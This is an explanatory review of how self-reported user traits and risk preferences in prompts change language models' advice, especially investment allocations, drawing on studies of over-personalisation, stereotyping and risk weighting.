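# Prompting language models with users' self-reported traits and risk preferences: effects and limits

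## What it means to tell a model about its user

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Those weights stay fixed when someone chats with a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, but the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and usually some instructions from the company that runs the product.

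People can put facts about themselves into a prompt. A nurse who asks about a drug can mention being a nurse, and a saver can write "I am cautious with money". The model's answer often changes as a result. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, describes an ordinary model as mapping a question *q* to a response *y*, and a personalised model as mapping the question and a user profile *p* to a response, so that *y* = *f*(*q*, *p*). If the question stays the same and one line of the profile changes, any difference in the response beyond the model's ordinary random variation is the effect of that change.

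The effect is convenient to measure in financial advice, because *y* can be a single number, the percentage of someone's savings to hold in stocks. Financial advice is also a common use of language models. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans.

### Three routes into the prompt

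The simplest way for users to tell a model about themselves is to include the information in their question. "I'm 34, I rent, and I hate losing money. How much of my savings should be in stocks?" contains three stated attributes, meaning facts, traits or preferences that users report about themselves. Together they form the user profile for that answer. Unless the product stores these attributes, the model won't have them in a new conversation.

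A standing profile saves users from repeating details about themselves in each chat. In ChatGPT, this profile goes in the custom instructions field in settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, whatever the user writes there applies immediately to all chats, including existing ones. The field holds 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests filling it with stable details such as a job ("I'm a finance manager") or a preferred tone, and describing the current task in the chat.

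Claude has a similar box, "Instructions for Claude". Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes it as an account-wide setting that applies to every conversation, whereas project instructions apply only within one project. Employers can also set instructions for their whole staff. Anthropic recommends keeping these short because the text accompanies every message that anyone in the organisation sends. A personal profile presumably works in much the same way, with the software adding the same paragraph to every prompt, whatever the topic.

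People put both instructions and facts into such fields, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of each. "Always give me vegetarian recipes" is an instruction, which the model only has to follow. "Remember that I don't own a car" is a fact, and the model has to work out when it is relevant. It matters a great deal for planning a weekend trip but not for writing a cover letter. Much of the difficulty with stated attributes comes from making that judgment.

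In the remaining route, the model asks users about themselves, and their replies become part of the prompt. Researchers call this elicitation, and a question that the model asks before answering is a clarifying question. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), published when the feature launched that November, described an exchange in which ChatGPT asks about the budget, who the item is for and which features matter before it compiles a buyer's guide. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT may also ask follow-up questions when someone starts an image from a template. Users can also request clarifying questions in their standing profile, for which OpenAI's suggested lines include "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear".

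The routes differ in how much the user has to guess. A user writing a question has to guess which facts are relevant. With a profile, they have to do this months ahead, for questions that have not yet come up. If the model asks a clarifying question, the user has less to guess, but the exchange takes an extra turn.

### Personas, memory, records and retraining

Telling a model about its user differs from persona assignment, which means telling the model to be a certain kind of person. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor", to which a sensible reply might be a worked lesson for a child. If the user instead writes "I am an elementary-school tutor", a sensible reply might discuss teaching methods. The two are easy to confuse because the research literature uses the word "persona" for both. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*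 (2024) separates them by whether the persona belongs to the model (role-playing) or to the user (personalisation). Experiments showing that a model can imitate a cautious investor are therefore not yet evidence that it advises one well.

Models can also infer users' traits and preferences without any self-description. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. Explicit statements are very informative, but users make few of them, so developers often rely on inference. ChatGPT's memory feature uses both. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the feature's possible sources. The distinction is blurred in practice, because a remark retrieved from an old chat was once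 a stated attribute, even if the user has forgotten making it.

Models often infer users' preferences incorrectly. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can pick up preferences that users reveal only indirectly in long conversation histories. Leading models were 48.9% accurate when a preference fit a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it ran against the stereotype. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the models had to distinguish the user's own preferences from other people's. The models seem to fall back on what is typical of a group, so users who differ from their group would benefit most from a short statement about themselves.

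A model can also learn about its user from records. OpenAI's finance feature lets users in the United States connect bank accounts and credit reports, so ChatGPT can base a savings plan on what they actually spent on restaurants. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* also invites users to add self-reported information that bank statements don't show, such as "I want to keep at least [amount] in checking", which ChatGPT can save as "financial memories" for later conversations about money.

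Describing a user in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining alters them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, contrasts methods that work through the prompt with methods that adjust some of a model's parameters for each user. Prompting takes few resources and doesn't require storing separate parameters for each person. However, Gârbacea cautions that long histories lose detail when fitted into a prompt, and that prompts steer surface behaviour more easily than the underlying reasoning. The two approaches can also be combined. OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models, including by teaching them to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it". This retraining applies to all users and targets how strongly a model reacts to a profile.

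### Risk tolerance, risk capacity and actual behaviour

Risk tolerance, or how much uncertainty about outcomes a person is willing to accept, is the stated attribute with the best measurements behind it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) introduce the idea in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there, while a table at the mediocre one is certain. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one.

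Some invented numbers make the disagreement precise. Let the mediocre dinner be worth 10, the better one 24 and a wasted trip 0. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 0 = 12 on average. This average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the gamble's expected utility. Anyone who cared about nothing else would choose the gamble, since 12 is more than 10. Kate agrees with Nate about every number and still declines, because she gives more weight to the bad outcome. An assistant that knew only her restaurant rankings and the odds would send her to the wrong place. One could reply that Kate simply values certainty and that her utilities should include this. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss that approach but prefer to treat the attitude to risk as something separate. (Whether an AI agent should copy such an attitude at all is a further dispute.)

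Surveys measure risk tolerance more crudely. The Survey of Consumer Finances, a large study of American households, asks people to choose among four statements about saving and investing, from "Take substantial financial risks expecting to earn substantial returns" to "Not willing to ...". Other studies ask for a rating from 0 to 10. An AI adviser typically has answers like these to work with.

Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to take risk, while risk capacity is the loss they can afford given their age, income, wealth and when they need the money. Morningstar's *Risk Tolerance and Risk Capacity* describes prospective homebuyers who have stayed calm through market swings but need their down payment in twelve months. Stocks lose money over about 20% of twelve-month periods, so the homebuyers have a low risk capacity for that money despite their high tolerance. ESMA's *Guidelines on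 certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the EU's securities regulator, place the ability to bear losses under a client's financial situation and risk tolerance under the client's objectives. Advisers need both to assess suitability, the legal requirement that advice fit the client. If a user tells a model only "I'm comfortable with risk," the model still lacks the information it needs about their risk capacity.

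The risk preferences people state may also differ from those their choices reveal, which economists call stated and revealed preferences. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, compared the two using data on real households. In the 2022 survey, one extra point on the 0–10 rating went with only 0.9 percentage points more of a household's financial assets in stocks, holding other facts about the household constant. For the 100 households they examined, that implied a stock share between 26% and 37% across the whole scale, from unwilling to take any risk to fully prepared for it. Answers to the older four-level question tracked behaviour better, with each level going with 10.4 percentage points more in stocks.

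A household's portfolio may not show its true risk preference, and its stated preference can still be informative when the two differ. Households are slow to change their investments, as Bakshi and colleagues point out, and some might be better off holding what their answers suggest. But a model that takes a risk rating at face value is relying on an answer only loosely related to the user's past behavior.

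### Four ways an answer can fit its user badly

An answer is calibrated to the user when the stated attribute changes it in the right direction, by the right amount, and only where that attribute matters.

A model may overreact to what it is told about its user. In an example from OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a user who has said that they dislike clowns asks for goofy dog costumes, and ChatGPT leaves out the clown costumes, although the user might have been happy with one on a dog. In a test of financial advice, Bakshi and colleagues changed only the answer to the four-level question, and seven models changed their recommended stock share by 19.5 to 28.5 points per level. Some change is appropriate because the question is meant to influence the advice, but Bakshi and colleagues argue that one such answer cannot support this much.

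A model may also react too little to what it is told, as when it gives a nurse and a layperson the same explanation of a drug. This failure is harder to demonstrate. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) added one, three or five facts about invented users to questions on health and money, and had a language model judge how safe the replies were for those users. Even adding the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant did not fully raise the scores to the level the judge gave when it knew nothing about the user. The models may have underused the facts they had, but the full profiles contained 14 items, so part of the shortfall may come from facts missing from the prompts.

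Sometimes the amount doesn't matter because the attribute is irrelevant to the question. When custom instructions first appeared in 2023, SlashGear's *ChatGPT's New Custom Instructions Let It Remember Things About You Between Chats* relayed an example of this over-personalisation, in which a programmer mentions a programming language in the profile and then gets food recipes written as code. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats the problem as a choice made before answering, when the model should decide whether to apply or suppress each preference. It should suppress those that are irrelevant, inappropriate or at odds with what the user actually wants. A standing profile makes this error more likely because, as *VIBE-Bench* describes the problem, the profile stays the same for all of a user's questions while the preference that should guide the answer varies.

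Finally, the self-description may be false or incomplete, so a model can use its prompt perfectly and still advise badly. ESMA warns firms that investors answer questionnaires wrongly when the wording is technical or the layout nudges them towards an option. People also leave things out. In another part of their study, Kempermann and colleagues used questions that contained no personal facts. The judge rated the replies 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user, and about 3 out of 7 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example someone with heavy debts and no one to turn to.

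How strongly a model should react to a self-description also depends on how reliable the description is. In the household survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of respondents chose a different answer to the risk question two years later. Some presumably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell in between, and others probably ticked a different box without changing their views. A 25-point change in the recommended stock allocation might suit a saver whose answer is stable but be far too large for one who would answer differently next month.

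## How stated personality, gender and experience change an answer

Financial advisers ask about risk tolerance because the answer should change their advice. It is less clear what a model should do when users mention their gender, their personality or how much they know. Such statements can change an answer's tone, level of detail, factual content and recommendations. A warmer tone does little harm if the model has guessed wrong about users, but a different recommendation may lead them to lose money or miss an evening with friends.

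### Detail and tone

Users who say how much they know about a subject usually want an explanation at that level. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers that explain basic concepts in plain language, while experts want dense answers that start with the conclusion, use technical terms freely and skip the basics.

Older models were poor at matching explanations to a reader's education. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Human raters, who did not know the intended reader, identified the right level only about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from websites. The raters judged most of GPT-4's explanations suitable for high-school readers, whatever level the prompt had specified.

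More recent models sometimes adjust too much. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice on quitting smoking that six models gave to twelve invented users, who differed in life stage and expertise. In every model except GPT-5.5, self-described experts got fewer basic facts than novices who asked the same question. The missing material included facts about prescription medicines, health risks and telephone quit lines. A prompt designed to guarantee a minimum of facts narrowed the gap in three of those five models. The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

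*Clarify User Expertise* recommends leaving out the basics for experts, so the two papers seem to conflict. Whether to leave them out depends largely on whether they are background to the answer or the answer itself. A pharmacist who asks how a drug acts on the brain doesn't need a definition of nicotine. But if the same pharmacist asks which medicines help people quit, the list of medicines is the answer, and a model that omits it because the user is an expert has not answered the question.

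A description of the user can also change how kindly a model criticises their work. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, for a teacher's comments on 600 eighth-grade essays, then repeated the request with the same essays and one added sentence about the student. The models gave enthusiastic comments ("I love this example!") to students described as unmotivated and direct criticism to those described as motivated. Students described as English learners got corrections of spelling and grammar at the expense of comments on their argument, as did students described as Hispanic, although the prompt didn't mention their English. These descriptions came from the teacher's side, but a student who typed the same sentence about themselves would put much the same text into the prompt.

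Tan and colleagues measured the effect by counting the words most typical of comments to each group. For Black students, these words rose from 1.0% to 2.9% of the text when the prompt mentioned their race. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the words for being more common in those same comments. More tellingly, a stated label often had about ten times as much effect on the wording as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay.

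### Gender and experience in financial advice

In financial advice, researchers can measure how much a label changes the recommendation as well as the wording. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write the messages they would send to an AI financial adviser. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

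The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each year the simulation picks a message by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own. A message from a 23-year-old earning $30,000, for example, becomes one from a 22-year-old earning $29,480. GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words, and a smaller model converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then adds random events, such as a pay rise, a lay-off or a fall in the stock market.

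Most respondents would have been better off following the advice. It had nearly everyone build up savings and own stocks, whereas a third of the respondents owned no stocks. But the outcomes differed by group when the simulation used only one group's messages at a time. Every group faced the same simulated luck, so the differences come from the messages and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Messages compared | Wealth at 60 | Amount saved | Average share in stocks and other risky assets |
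|---|---|---|---|
| Women's with men's | 4.10% lower | No clear difference | 3.48 points lower |
| Low with high financial literacy | 4.11% lower | No clear difference | 2.35 points lower |
| No experience of AI financial advice with some | 5.71% lower | 4.32% lower | No clear difference |

Choukhmane and colleagues summarise these gaps as 4–5% of wealth at retirement, and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. For the rows on literacy and experience, the researchers measured both in a survey but did not add them to the messages, so GPT-5.2 was responding only to what people had chosen to write, not to a label. It advised inexperienced users to save less because they asked differently.

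Small differences in stock share add up to noticeable differences in wealth because they recur every year. If stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than bonds, holding 3.48 percentage points less in stocks reduces wealth by about 0.17% a year (0.0348 × 5). If the average dollar has been invested for 20 years by age 60, the loss comes to about 3.5%, not far from the simulated 4.1%.

The gender gap could have two sources. Women might ask different questions, or GPT-5.2 might answer the same question differently when it comes from a woman. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not mention the writer's gender and put either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the top, at random. Half the men's messages therefore appeared to come from women, and the other way round. They then fitted an equation of this form:

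stock share = *a* × (a woman wrote the message) + *b* × (the label reads "woman") + *c*

Each bracket equals 1 if its content is true and 0 if it is false, and *c* depends on the person's age, income and employment. Because the labels are random, they are unrelated to what the message asks, so *b* isolates the effect of the label. The estimates were −0.92 percentage points for *a* and −0.54 for *b*, which add up to a gap of 1.46 points. About two thirds of the gap (0.92 / 1.46 = 63%) comes from what people ask, and the rest comes from how the model treats the label.

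The topics users wrote about can explain the larger part of the difference. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt, bank deposits and credit unions. A model that recommends fewer stocks to someone who asks about deposits may just be answering the question.

The label's half-point effect is small and, by the same rough arithmetic as above, would cost about 0.5% of wealth by age 60. By comparison, one step on the four-level risk question moved the recommended stock share by at least 19.5 points in tests by Bakshi and colleagues, though with a different set-up. The experiment may understate the effect of gender because it left out people who had mentioned their gender unprompted. The gap between men and women was considerably larger among those people, which is partly why the gap here is 1.46 points, well below the 3.48 in the table.

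### Group labels and the traits they suggest

Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the label's effect is a fair inference or a stereotype. GPT-5.2 may use gender as a clue to risk tolerance or financial needs, or it may reproduce a bias in its training data. One could test this by adding the label to messages that already state the writer's risk tolerance and needs. If the model uses gender only as a clue to these, the label should make almost no difference.

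Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, made a related comparison with autism as the label. They took twelve stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or obsessive, and produced dilemmas relevant to each. In one, a tired user asks whether to accept colleagues' invitation to drinks. The researchers added a trait ("I have poor social skills"), the opposite trait, a disclosure ("I am autistic") or nothing, and collected 345,000 answers from six models.

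Replacing a trait with its opposite changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and disclosing autism did so in 36. These counts are not quite comparable, because two opposite traits contrast more strongly than disclosing autism and not mentioning it. Still, disclosing autism sometimes changed the advice greatly, mostly towards avoidance. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74.4% of the time when they had disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when they had not.

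The effect of telling a model that the user was autistic had a low correlation with the effect of stating a trait such as "introverted" or "obsessive", averaging between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. This suggests that the models did not simply take "autistic" to mean those traits, since the label would then have mattered most in the same dilemmas as the traits. In the dilemmas about dating and about confronting a stranger, the effects of disclosure only weakly matched those of the trait. The models may have associated autism with a general need for protection.

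Of the 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found the cautious advice supportive and others found it infantilising. One complained that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". The six models are now old, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the complaint applies to any model that gives advice based on a group.

Some labels also change models' answers while their counterparts have little effect. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compared answers to mental-health questions from users who said they were LGBTQIA+, users who said they were straight and users who stated neither. Only answers to the first group contained stereotypes. Some dwelt needlessly on the user's identity and linked it to past rejection or emotional vulnerability. The models mostly treated being straight as irrelevant. This difference can be justified, since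 family rejection distresses some gay people, but a user asking about insomnia or exam nerves may have no such history.

### Personality labels and past preferences

A personality trait at least describes the individual. Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Someone who tells a model they are introverted (low in extraversion) presumably hopes it will work out what they would enjoy.

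Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, tested how much such labels help. They used a language model to generate 1,200 preferences, each with a multiple-choice question that someone with that preference would answer in a particular way. One question asks how to get tickets for a music festival, with options ranging from a pass for the crowded pit by the stage to a package with a quiet private lounge. They gave the model being tested trait labels, five of the user's preferences on other topics that reflect the same trait, or both, but never the preference that would reveal the answer.

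With no information about the user, Gemma-3-4B, a small model, chose the right option 25.75% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Personality labels alone raised this to 37.75%, past preferences alone to 63%, and the two together to 76%. With labels alone, accuracy was almost perfect for users high in openness or extraversion but 0% for introverts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has biased models towards socially desirable traits, so that Gemma picked the sociable option even for people whose label ruled it out.

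Larger models seem to have no such trouble. With labels alone, GPT-4o mini scored 97.25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.75%, but Zhao and colleagues had also put trait labels on the four options, so the models only needed to match labels. The researchers had also designed the right option to express the trait, which favoured this approach.

Their second test, on a set of preferences called PrefEval, is a better guide to ordinary use. Other researchers had compiled PrefEval without personality in mind. With trait labels alone, accuracy was 48.3%, hardly better than the 46.25% without any information. With past preferences it was 82.5%, and adding trait labels to them made no difference. Even preferences that reflected a mixture of traits gave 67.5%. A few examples of what someone likes were therefore far more useful than a correct description of their personality.

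*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a model adapts its messages to their Big Five traits. Ninety adults described five moments from their past week, and GPT-4o wrote messages for each moment encouraging them to be physically active. It had the person's trait profile for only some of the messages. Comparisons within the same person found no detectable difference between the two kinds of message on any of 17 ratings, including how personal the message seemed.

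Hofer and colleagues did find that participants who received a larger share of adapted messages rated the messages overall as more personal, appropriate and professional. Ratings were roughly 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale in the quarter of participants with the largest share than in the quarter with the smallest. The researchers suggest that adaptation may build rapport gradually, without anyone noticing it in a single message, but the evidence for this is thin. Each participant's share was between 40% and 57%, and it depended on GPT-4o's decisions about when a message was appropriate, not on random assignment. All the ratings also came from one session, which leaves little time for rapport to build. The comparison within the same person is stronger evidence, and it gives no reason to think that the trait profile improved a message.

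A trait in the prompt may also change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Personality Illusion*, where they assigned traits to the model rather than to the user. When they told 12 models to be agreeable, the models scored much higher on agreeableness in a personality questionnaire. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the researchers also tested for sycophancy by giving each model a moral dilemma, then repeating it with a user's opposing opinion attached. The agreeable persona had little or no consistent effect on how often the models switched sides. Likewise, a persona with strong self-control raised the models' self-control scores but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over in a gambling game.

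The equivalent for a user's trait would be an answer that opens with "since you value quiet time" and then gives the same recommendation anyone would get. That can happen, but *The Personality Illusion* is weak evidence that it usually does. In Wohn and colleagues' dilemmas, stating a user's trait nearly always changed the recommendation itself. Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and might apply a persona more consistently.

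### Individual facts and group averages

A stated attribute is most useful when the model can apply it to the decision with little guessing, as it can with past choices and specific dislikes. A claim of expertise helps the model decide how to explain something, but not which facts the person can do without. "I'm introverted" requires more guessing, because some introverts would rather skip a party and others would rather go for an hour.

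Of the traits a user might state, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation usually narrow down the right answer least, even when the group averages are accurate. In an invented example, the right stock share averages 3 percentage points lower for women than for men, with a standard deviation of 25 points within each group. If there are equal numbers of men and women, gender accounts for 1.5² / (1.5² + 25²), or about 0.4%, of the variation between people. Adjusting for gender would therefore make a model's advice to an individual barely more accurate, even if the adjustment matched the average difference.

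Sometimes a user's group is itself relevant to the answer. A woman planning her pension may want the model to use women's life expectancy, and an autistic user may want advice that draws on other autistic people's experience. Otherwise, a more specific statement is better. For example, a user who finds noisy bars exhausting can say so in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to guess it from a diagnosis.

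## How a stated risk preference changes advice

A stated risk preference needs less interpretation than a gender or a diagnosis, and models given one generally adjust their advice in the right direction. They do worse at adjusting it by the right amount and at weighing the preference against the user's age, debts and plans.

### From risk-averse to risk-seeking

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models fill in a questionnaire from the brokerage Charles Schwab. Two of its seven questions cover when the investor will need the money. The other five determine a risk score and cover investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, past investments, reactions to a loss and the preferred mix of risk and return. The prompt told the model to suppose it was a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking individual, and each model completed the questionnaire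 100 times under each description.

Average risk scores were near 10 for the risk-averse investor, near 20 for the risk-neutral one and between 34 and 39 for the risk-seeking one. This is an easy test, because one question asks how willing the investor is to take risks and the prompt nearly supplies the answer. The model is also playing an investor rather than advising one, but a model that failed this test could hardly be trusted to advise anyone.

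Cho and colleagues also tried descriptions that mentioned only wealth, experience or age. These moved the risk score too, as the differences between the extreme descriptions show:

| Change in the description | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse to risk-seeking | +27.5 | +24.3 | +29.6 |
| Below-average to above-average wealth | +16.4 | +23.0 | +23.7 |
| No investing experience to professional experience | +17.1 | +17.0 | +18.9 |
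| In their 50s to in their 20s | +10.0 | +3.0 | +8.1 |

Experience has an effect partly because the questionnaire awards points for knowledge. The effect of wealth is harder to explain, because in Gemini it was almost as large as that of the risk preference, although the questions are mostly about willingness to take risks. The models seem to have conflated risk tolerance with risk capacity, the ability to absorb losses. It would therefore help a wealthy, risk-averse investor to mention both facts.

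The risk labels also changed answers about how long to invest. When the description went from risk-averse to risk-seeking, GPT-4o's time score (higher means a longer investment) rose from 12.3 to 17.8, while Gemini's fell from 18 to 10. The labels don't include when the person needs the money, and the two models made opposite assumptions about it.

Stating a risk preference directly changes a model's behaviour more than describing a personality. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared several ways of giving simulated agents five levels of appetite for risk, with ten agents at each level. A plain statement of the agent's disposition moved its behaviour across the full range of a fitted risk measure, while a Big Five personality description covered little more than half of that range.

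### Recognising a preference and acting on it

A model may correctly identify someone as cautious but fail to make cautious choices for them. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this by giving two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three tasks of increasing difficulty. The tasks involved 400 invented people, whose profiles included details such as job, hobbies and politics.

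In the easiest task, the models had to classify each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and OLMo's figures were 90% and 16%. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because studies find that women are more cautious on average. That seems generous, since an average difference between the sexes doesn't mean that nearly every woman is risk-averse.

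The models then role-played each person and divided $10 between an S&P 500 fund and Treasury notes. Llama put an average of $6.33 into the fund when playing men and $5.11 when playing women. The difference was in the same direction as in the first task, but it was modest given how sharply Llama had separated men from women there.

The hardest task used gambles, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, which is worth $130 on average. The model compared each gamble with a list of guaranteed sums. A cautious person might accept $115 for certain, while someone who enjoys risk might hold out for $150. From the points at which the model switched between the gamble and the guaranteed sum, the researchers estimated how much value it placed on winning or losing an amount *x*:

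value of winning *x* = *x*^α

value of losing *x* = −λ*x*^β

The exponents α and β describe how quickly value grows with the amount, and λ describes how heavily losses weigh. Most people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. For Llama playing a man, the average estimates were α = 1.218, β = 1.121 and λ = 0.516, which make winning $100 worth about 273 and losing $100 worth about −90. For Llama playing a woman, the values are about 275 and −85. Llama had labelled almost all the women risk-averse, but when playing a woman it gambled as if a $100 loss mattered about a third as much as a $100 gain, nearly the same as when playing a man.

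In the published version of the paper, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's responses show the level of risk aversion or risk-seeking that suits the persona. They again found that models made reasonable decisions in simple settings and worse ones in complex settings. Retraining with Direct Preference Optimization helped with the parameters that concern losses. This method trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one.

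According to the earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues decided which response was better for each person using risk labels produced in the same way as in the first task. This is a weakness in the remedy, because the retrained model may act more consistently on a label that was largely a guess from the person's gender.

Larger models might handle the gambles better than these two, but details that should be irrelevant can change the risk preference they infer. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT, Claude and Gemini to score the risk appetite of user profiles. The scores shifted when the researchers changed details such as gender or country, and GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles.

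### When one answer outweighs the rest

Users can avoid such guesses by stating their preference, but a clear statement can influence the advice too much. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked how much of a model's investment advice depends on risk tolerance and how much on the rest of the client's profile. This is hard to tell from real clients, because older people tend to have more savings and fewer years left to invest, and any of these could explain a change in the advice.

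Ross and Lo avoided the problem by inventing 1,000 clients with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each characteristic across its whole range while keeping the characteristics almost unrelated to one another. The clients were 25 to 75 years old and earned between $15,000 and $920,000 a year. Their profiles also covered savings, debts, dependents, education, marital status, investment experience and how long they planned to invest. Risk tolerance had four levels, from conservative to aggressive.

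Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) then built a portfolio for each client from 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency. The models had to give percentages that added up to 100 and explain how the client's profile led to them.

Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model to the advice to find out which client characteristics drove the recommended percentages. The model used those characteristics to predict the percentage for each type of asset. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, its predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between clients, so it approximated them well.

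The simpler model also shows how much each characteristic contributes to the prediction. Ross and Lo turned the contributions into shares *s* that add up to 1, and defined feature concentration as the sum of their squares:

feature concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

If three characteristics have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the concentration is the sum of their squares, 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Ten equal shares would give 0.1, and a single characteristic with the entire share would give 1. Economists use the same sum to measure whether a few firms dominate a market.

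GPT-4o's stock allocations depended mostly on risk tolerance, which had a share of 88.2%. The allocations had a concentration of 0.78, nearly all of it due to risk tolerance, since the square of 0.882 is 0.778. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on a few prominent ones.

They put the weight on risk tolerance at 57–88% across most models, with age and investment timeline a distant second and income barely used. Their detailed results for stocks and bonds reach that range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, at least without web search. GPT-5.4 spread its weight more widely, as did GPT-5.4 Mini:

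| Weight on risk tolerance | Stocks, no search | Stocks, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Relying heavily on one client characteristic isn't always a fault. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important characteristic in every model was whether the client had an education goal, with an importance share of 83.8% in GPT-4o. The products included a college savings plan, which makes sense mainly for people saving for college, so an adviser could properly base a recommendation for one almost entirely on that goal.

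To measure how much the advice varies, which feature concentration doesn't show, Ross and Lo calculated the overlap between two clients' portfolios. They added up the smaller of the two clients' holdings in each product and divided by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund and another has the reverse, the overlap is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60) = 0.67. GPT-4o had the lowest average overlap of the four models, at 0.26, despite its high feature concentration. Its clients got quite different portfolios, but the differences in their stock holdings followed almost entirely from one answer.

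A stated risk preference can have a large effect on the recommended stock share without outweighing the rest of the profile. Bakshi and colleagues measured the size of that effect. Ross and Lo found that, in some models, little else in the profile affects the stock share.

Small adjustments are also rare because the models tend to recommend round numbers. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A model that rounds to multiples of five can't easily change someone's stock share by two points, even if a weak piece of information justifies only that much.

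### What web search changed

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search, which might have led the models to consider more of the client's situation. The models never searched when search was merely available, and they searched for only 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it. For the comparison, the prompt therefore required them to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice.

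Search reduced the weight on risk tolerance in some cases and raised it in others. The largest drop, from 82.4% to 42.1%, was in GPT-4o's allocations to cash and savings. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the weight rose for both stocks and bonds. The results for GPT-4o's stock allocations are hard to reconcile because Ross and Lo report a 16% rise in concentration but a fall in risk tolerance's share.

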